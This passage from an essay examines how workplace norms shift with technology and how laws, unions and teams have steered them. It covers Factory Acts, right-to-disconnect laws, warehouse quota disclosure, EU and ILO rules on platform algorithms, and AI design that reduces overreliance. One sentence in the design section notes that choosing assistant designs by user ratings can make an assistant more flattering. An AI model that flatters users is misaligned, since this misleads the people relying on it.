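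The philosopher Jon Elster studied a narrower problem, which he illustrated with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if someone has unknowingly adjusted it to what is available. If we judge the fox's welfare only by whether his wishes are satisfied, he has lost nothing. Similarly, an employee who can never keep her evenings free may come to feel that she didn't much enjoy them anyway, and a staff survey will record her as content.

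The employee who unknowingly gave up on her evenings has an adaptive preference in Elster's sense. Someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy getting up early does not, because she knows what she is doing and why. Nor does an employee who tries answering quickly and finds that she worries less, because she has learned something about herself. Huang's argument covers all three, since the change has altered each of them.

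Several tests might help distinguish a good change from one people have merely got used to, and the history of the clock shows how well each works. Huang proposes asking whether most people who take part in a protocol feel they gain more freedom than they lose. For the clock, the answer depends on when the question is asked. A weaver who kept Saint Monday would probably have rejected factory time, while his grandson, on strike for overtime pay, might have accepted the clock but objected to his wages. A majority can also outvote the people who lose the most. Huang thinks the clock time the British Empire imposed on its subjects constrained them without liberating them.

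Under a stricter test, a change passes only if informed people approve of it both before and after living with it. Researchers would tell people what the change is likely to involve before asking the first time, and remind them of what they gave up before asking again. Nobody surveyed English workers in this way, but their behaviour gives some idea of the answers. Shared clocks would probably pass, since families noted the hour of their children's births long before there were factories, and workers later used clock time to hold employers to an agreed finish. The very long working day would fail, because craftsmen avoided regular weeks when they could, and factory workers who had fully accepted the clock campaigned for a ten-hour day. The test can therefore distinguish between accepting clocks and accepting how employers used them. Its weakness is that people can't be fully informed about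 a change before they have lived with it.

The last test is whether people can refuse without penalty and still have something to go back to. Huang considers protocols especially bad when people have no option but to follow them. The Devon blacksmith who wouldn't get up at daybreak could refuse in this way, but Crowley's ironworkers could not. Clock time would fail this test today, since anyone who ignores it misses trains and appointments even if nobody punishes them, yet most people would keep it. A shared standard is useful because others follow it, so anyone who abandons it alone loses something, even when the standard is good. For such standards, a fairer question is whether the group could change them together.

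One person can stop using an email assistant and write her own replies, so it is easier to give up than the clock. The expectation of a reply within two hours is more like the clock, because anyone who ignores it alone keeps everyone else waiting. METR's developers were free to turn down the study, and many preferred to keep their AI tools. Their choice shows that they wanted the tools for themselves, but not whether they wanted the tools' possible effect on everyone's expectations.

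The firm could find out by letting employees choose the assistant and the reply speed separately. For two months, some of the full-access teams would keep the assistant but agree to answer ordinary messages the next day, so that employees who had talked themselves out of wanting slower replies could try them. Each team would then vote in secret, once on whether to keep the assistant and once on how soon to expect an answer.

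## How people have steered such changes

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't foresee its effects, and by the time they can see them, changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, a firm that has just bought an email assistant can switch off its usage logs in a minute, but nobody there knows yet whether the logs will matter. Two years later, everyone may know that managers use the logs to rank staff, but by then appraisals, staffing and clients' expectations may all depend on the tool.

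Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer choices they could easily reverse, and to keep looking for signs that they had chosen wrongly. The firm could follow this advice by buying the assistant for six months, keeping its old letter templates and leaving usage out of appraisals during the trial.

Late action can still work. British mills had been running for decades before Parliament shortened the working day of any adult in them.

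### Limiting hours and checking clocks

Parliament first limited working hours in 1802, for pauper apprentices, the poor children who worked in the earliest mills. It did not limit adults' hours until 1844, and then only for women in textiles, according to Burchell, Deakin and colleagues (2024) in *The future of work and working time*. The 1844 Act also made it illegal for mill owners to cheat workers by putting the clock back at night. Owners had to time the working day by a public clock, or by another clock that a factory inspector had approved, and post the hours where workers could read them.

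Some owners responded with relays, in which women and children started and stopped at different times. An inspector who visited at six in the evening could not easily tell how long each person had been there. Parliament ended this in the 1850s by banning staggered starts and finishes. The law did not limit men's hours, but men benefited too, because they worked alongside women and the mills could not sensibly run without the women.

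The Acts of the 1840s established a ten-hour day only in textiles. Burchell and colleagues explain that unions then won it in other trades through collective bargaining. Some employers also came to accept shorter weeks because tired workers produced little in the last hours of a six-day week. But shop assistants, clerks and servants, whom neither the law nor the unions protected, often worked very long hours until the end of the century.

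This history is good evidence that a law can change what people consider a normal day, but it can't separate the effect of the Acts from that of the unions, because British working weeks fell mostly when unions were strong. By the end of the century, unions had largely stopped trying to suppress overtime and were bargaining for higher pay for it, as Thompson's third generation of factory workers had done. The normal week became the point where a higher rate of pay began, and many people kept working past it.

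### The right not to answer

Laws on evening messages apply the same idea to office work. Since January 2017, French companies with at least 50 employees have had to negotiate with staff representatives about a right to disconnect from work devices. If the two sides can't agree, the employer must write its own policy after consulting the representatives. The law leaves the details to each company, so one firm may block email at night while another only asks managers to be considerate.

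Since August 2024, individual employees in Australia have had the right to refuse to read or answer work messages outside their hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable. The right was extended to businesses with fewer than 15 employees a year later. Whether a refusal is reasonable depends on things like the reason for the message, how disruptive it is, whether the employee is paid to be available, and their role and family circumstances. A nurse could probably ignore a message at nine in the evening about next month's training, but perhaps not one about a change to her shift at six the next morning. If she and her employer can't settle a dispute, either can take it to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, which can order the employer to stop or the employee to answer.

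A right to disconnect removes a penalty for not answering messages at night, but colleagues may still believe that good employees answer. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed employees in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain. Its 2023 report found that people at companies with a right-to-disconnect policy were more satisfied with their jobs and their work-life balance, though these companies may also treat their staff better in other ways. Most employees still received messages outside working hours.

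These laws also assume that somebody sends a message the employee can refuse. At the technology company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, employees started AI tasks in the evening because they had just had an idea, without anyone messaging them.

### Making warehouse targets public

California's warehouse law, in force since January 2022, deals with the quotas and penalties that may make warehouse work more dangerous. Large warehouse employers must tell each worker in writing what quota applies to them and what may happen if they miss it. A worker who thinks a quota is unlawful can ask for their own speed records for the past 90 days. Employers may not enforce a quota that stops people from taking breaks, following safety rules or using the toilet, including reasonable time to walk there.

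The picker with a target of 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds, spent 27 minutes of her nine working hours on toilet trips. At that pace she could pick 2,565 items in the remaining 513 minutes, which averages 285 an hour over the nine hours. If her quota is averaged over the whole nine hours, she has to work faster than the target pace to make up for the toilet trips. Under California's law she could reasonably argue that the quota is too high, but she would need to know the target and have her records to prove it.

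New York passed a similar law in 2022, and Washington, Minnesota, Oregon and Illinois have followed. Minnesota's law also requires the state to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average.

In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or $100 each. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with one another. The commissioner replied that the law was meant to prevent such a system. If Amazon's argument held, an employer that ranks its staff could avoid a disclosure law by never writing down a number. Even a successful disclosure law doesn't lower a target, but it gives workers the information they need to challenge one.

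### Rules for software that manages people

The most detailed rules on algorithmic management are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies that use software to organise paid work for customers, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps.

Suppose a driver risks losing her account for refusing too many trips. Under the directive, the platform must tell her in plain language which main factors its software uses, how much each one counts and how her behaviour affects the result. It must also tell her before it changes the system in a way that affects her working conditions. Only a human may decide to suspend her, and the platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension starts. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

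Platforms may not process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, or collect data about them when they are neither working nor offering to work. They must also give workers a private way to contact one another. Self-employed drivers have all these rights, but the directive protects only those who legally count as employees from software that puts "undue pressure" on them. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a driver, the law will presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

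None of this requires a platform to show a driver the destination before she accepts a trip. She would know exactly how a refusal affects her account, but the platform could still count it against her.

Human decisions can also become a formality. Someone who has to approve 300 suspensions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The European Union tried to prevent this by requiring platforms to employ enough trained people to oversee the software, and by giving those people the authority to overrule it and protection against dismissal for doing so. Regulators will have to check whether those people ever overrule it. Careful human review could make a big difference to drivers. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a survey of platform workers in Texas by Human Rights Watch, the campaign group they work for. Nearly a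 third had lost access to an account at least once through an automated decision, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those people of wrongdoing.

Most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 for writing the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline.

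Unions also worry that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protection (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The directive forbids governments from using it as a reason to do so. In Germany, many delivery riders work for subcontractors rather than for the platform whose app they use. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a proposal from the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, to make platforms employ riders directly.

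On deadline day, the European Commission urged governments to act quickly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). When governments are late, the Commission usually first sends a formal letter that gives them two months to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can eventually fine them, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays to a law protecting whistleblowers.

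### An old law and a large fine

European data protection law already restricted fully automated decisions about people. CNIL, the French regulator that helped with the case, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 under that law in August 2026. Without any human involvement, Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings.

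The Dutch regulator's case against Uber over automated driver blocking began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. Rijo (2026) reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the practice ran from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has appealed against the fine. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

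A fine of this size gives other platforms a strong reason to involve people in such decisions. But the regulator took six years to impose it, and by then the practice had been over for four years. A driver who wrongly lost her account in 2019 needed a review that week. The new directive's two-week limit would help a driver in her position much more, if her government adopts and enforces it.

### The first international standard

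At its June 2026 conference, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions agree on labour standards, adopted Convention 193, a treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. The United States voted against it, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*.

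The convention is looser than the EU directive:

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| What workers learn about the software | The main factors, how much each counts and how their behaviour affects decisions | That the platform uses it, and how far it affects their conditions or access to work |
| Who decides on a suspension | A human being | Software may decide, but the platform needs "appropriate human involvement" in explanations and reviews |
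| Written reasons for a suspension | By the day it takes effect | On request |
| Time limit for a review | Two weeks | "Without unreasonable delay" |
| Where it applies | In all 27 member states, once each has passed its own law | In countries that ratify it |

De Stefano argues that a review must involve a person who can hear the worker's side and reverse the decision, because software that checks its own result would use the same data and logic. He helped the workers' side during the negotiations, and platforms may prefer a narrower reading. Bot Populi, an online publication, points out that platforms don't have to disclose what their software is designed to achieve or what kinds of data it uses.

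Workers can also leave a situation without undue consequences if they reasonably believe it poses an imminent and serious danger. A courier could therefore stop delivering in a storm, and the platform should not let its software penalize her for it.

Convention n°193 binds only countries that ratify it, as the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work in the platform* explains. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still urging their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. It is therefore much too early to look for effects on drivers' working lives.

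Both sets of rules apply only to platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* observes that a warehouse picker or an insurance clerk may work under very similar software to platform workers but have different rights. Protecting office workers from being ranked by their AI use will require other laws or an agreement with the employer.

### Agreements between workers and employers

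Hollywood screenwriters won rules on AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under their agreement, a studio could not require a writer to use AI software, and it had to tell writers when material it gave them came from AI. Writers could use AI if the studio agreed. The agreement let writers decline to use AI, but it could not stop a studio from preferring writers who finished sooner.

Other unions have bargained over monitoring. The 2023 contract between the American delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union barred cameras that face the driver. An earlier contract had already limited UPS's power to dismiss drivers based solely on location tracking. Such terms let a company keep using its equipment to find parcels but restrict how it can use that equipment to punish workers.

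German law gives elected works councils a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a works council could not veto an employer's decision to let staff use ChatGPT. Staff used it through their own private accounts, and the employer could not monitor them that way because it had no access to the records. The council would have had a much stronger case if the company had provided accounts with usage logs. German employees can therefore bargain when an optional assistant begins to create records their employer can see, well before anyone uses those records in an appraisal.

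Volkswagen and its works council made a more drastic agreement in 2011. For more than a thousand German employees with company BlackBerrys, the server stopped forwarding email half an hour after their shift ended and started again half an hour before the next one. Since none of them received email during those hours, no one had to worry about looking lazy for not answering. Few workers can get such terms, however. Burchell and colleagues note that collective bargaining has weakened in many countries, particularly Britain.

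### Time off that a whole team protects

A team can also change its norms without a union or a law. Leslie Perlow of Harvard Business School tested this at the Boston Consulting Group, where consultants were used to being available at all hours. She and Jessica Porter described the first experiments in *Making Time Off Predictable—and Required* (2009).

In one team, each consultant had to take a full day off in the middle of every week. In another, each person had one evening a week free from work and messages after six. The team scheduled these evenings in advance, so colleagues knew who would be away and could cover for them. Everyone also met each week to discuss how the plan was going and how they felt about the work.

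The evening off had to be compulsory. If it had been optional, an ambitious consultant might have kept working to impress the partners, and the others would have felt they had to do the same. In Granovetter's terms, the rule made everyone change at once, so nobody had to wait for a colleague to go first.

People on these teams reported more satisfaction with their jobs and work-life balance than colleagues on other teams. They also thought they communicated better, which helped their client work. The firm later extended the practice to hundreds of teams. But it didn't assign teams at random, the consultants rated themselves, and a Harvard professor's attention may have encouraged them. The experiments are convincing evidence that demanding client work can continue when people are sometimes unreachable, but weaker evidence of how much the evenings off and the weekly conversations each contributed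 to the improvement.

Ranganathan and Ye have proposed similar habits for work with AI. Before an important decision, a team might pause to hear one argument against it and check how the decision serves the team's goals. Teams could also sequence their work, for example by holding non-urgent notifications until a natural break instead of responding whenever an AI agent finishes something. Nobody has yet tested these proposals together.

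An experiment with phones gives some support to the idea about notifications. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people in India to different notification settings for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who got them as usual. Those who got none felt more anxious and more worried about missing something. The participants changed only their own phones, though, and people in an office would also have to agree on which messages can wait.

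### Designs that make people think

Product designers can help users keep their own judgement. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. Some saw an AI's suggestion and its explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

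These small obstacles made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but did not eliminate the problem. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A company that chose designs by user ratings would therefore tend to drop the most effective ones. Choosing by ratings can also make an assistant more flattering.

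In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all introduced learning modes, in which their assistants ask questions and give hints before giving answers. The Turkish maths experiment supports this approach, since students who practised with a hint-giving tutor avoided most of the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused. But those students could not switch to the ordinary chatbot in class. At home, a tired student can usually leave a learning mode with one click, so these modes will be most helpful to students who already want to learn.

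OpenAI began reminding people to take breaks during long ChatGPT sessions, but users can easily dismiss the reminders. There is better evidence for limits that people set for themselves in advance. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave a random group of American smartphone users an app for setting daily limits on their future use. The app cut the time they spent on social media and similar apps by about 16%. The result suggests that many people want help with their own habits, but such limits don't help a worker whose boss expects them to use an assistant.

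In Giurge and Bohns's experiments, when an email included a short note that it could wait, recipients judged more accurately how soon the sender expected a reply. An email assistant could offer to add such a note whenever someone writes in the evening. Colleagues would soon learn to ignore the note if senders didn't mean it.

Developers have also published rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if that person has said they want to improve. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should avoid flattery and support users' ties with other people. These rules let outsiders compare what a company intends with what its assistant does, but they are not evidence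 that the company has succeeded.

### How the Amish decide

The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America known for driving horse-drawn buggies, accept some new devices and reject others. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes how they decide. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, has a set of mostly unwritten rules called the Ordnung, which members reaffirm together twice a year before communion. Some people may start using a new device while their neighbours and church leaders watch how it affects family and community life. If they dislike the results, the church can ask everyone to give it up.

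In the early twentieth century, some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had phones at home. Church leaders came to see these phones as a source of gossip and a substitute for visiting, and banned them around 1910. But people still needed to call a doctor or a vet, so districts later allowed several families to share a phone in a small hut outside, where it would not interrupt dinner.

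Among the Amish, a few families try a device before everyone depends on it, which is close to Collingridge's advice. The Amish also decide separately whether to allow a device and how people may use it, as an office would if it kept an email assistant but agreed to answer emails the next day.

Other groups would find the method hard to copy. Amish families live near one another, share a religion and broadly agree about what they want technology to protect. Adults choose baptism, but baptised members who persistently break the rules may be excommunicated and shunned, and can lose close contact with friends and relatives. Few people would want an employer to have that kind of power. Employees also disagree about what they value, and most can't vote on what their firm buys.

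Even the Amish find some devices hard to control. Neighbours could see a telephone wire running to a house, but a mobile phone in a pocket is easy to miss, and an AI assistant is even harder to detect. A team could realistically copy part of the Amish method by trying a tool for a fixed time, discussing what it has changed, and deciding how to use it before anyone's targets depend on it.

### The case for leaving norms alone

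Opponents of the Factory Acts warned that shorter hours would ruin the mills. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior divided a working day of eleven and a half hours into 23 half-hours. In his example, the goods made in the first 20 replaced the owner's capital, the next half-hour's goods paid for wear on the building and machines, and only the last two half-hours produced a profit. He concluded that a day one hour shorter would leave no profit. He mistakenly treated the cost of raw cotton as fixed, but a mill that closes an hour earlier uses less of it.

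Although Senior was wrong, other warnings about costs can be right. Deliveroo left Spain in late 2021, a few months after a new law there presumed that delivery riders were employees. It was a small competitor, so the law may not have been the only reason. A rider who lost flexible work because of the law would still have good grounds to complain. The ILO says its convention is not meant to reduce flexibility. A platform can let employees choose their hours, but it then has to pay for more of their waiting time, and may respond by limiting how many people can log in.

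Rules can also preserve the habits of the time in which they were written. Burchell and colleagues note that laws protecting women from long hours went along with a complete ban on women working in underground mines, because lawmakers saw women as weaker and wanted to protect their ability to have children. Rules about after-hours email may also become outdated. If AI agents soon handle most routine messages between firms, a ban on evening email could delay work that would disturb nobody.

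Some people also like the new norm. A father who collects his children at half past three may be glad to answer email at nine in the evening, which Volkswagen's server would have prevented. The Australian law suits him better, because colleagues may still write to each other at any hour and nobody has to answer unless there is a good reason to. But his evening messages may still put pressure on a colleague, so leaving everyone free to choose also favors some preferences over others. He could write at nine and schedule the messages to arrive in the morning.

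These objections apply most to permanent rules that prescribe one way of working, and much less to telling people their targets, letting them challenge a suspension, or trying an evening off for three months. The European Union will also have a chance to correct its mistakes, because the Commission must review the Platform Work Directive by 2 December 2029 and propose changes where needed. But most governments are already late, so the Commission may have little experience to review by then.
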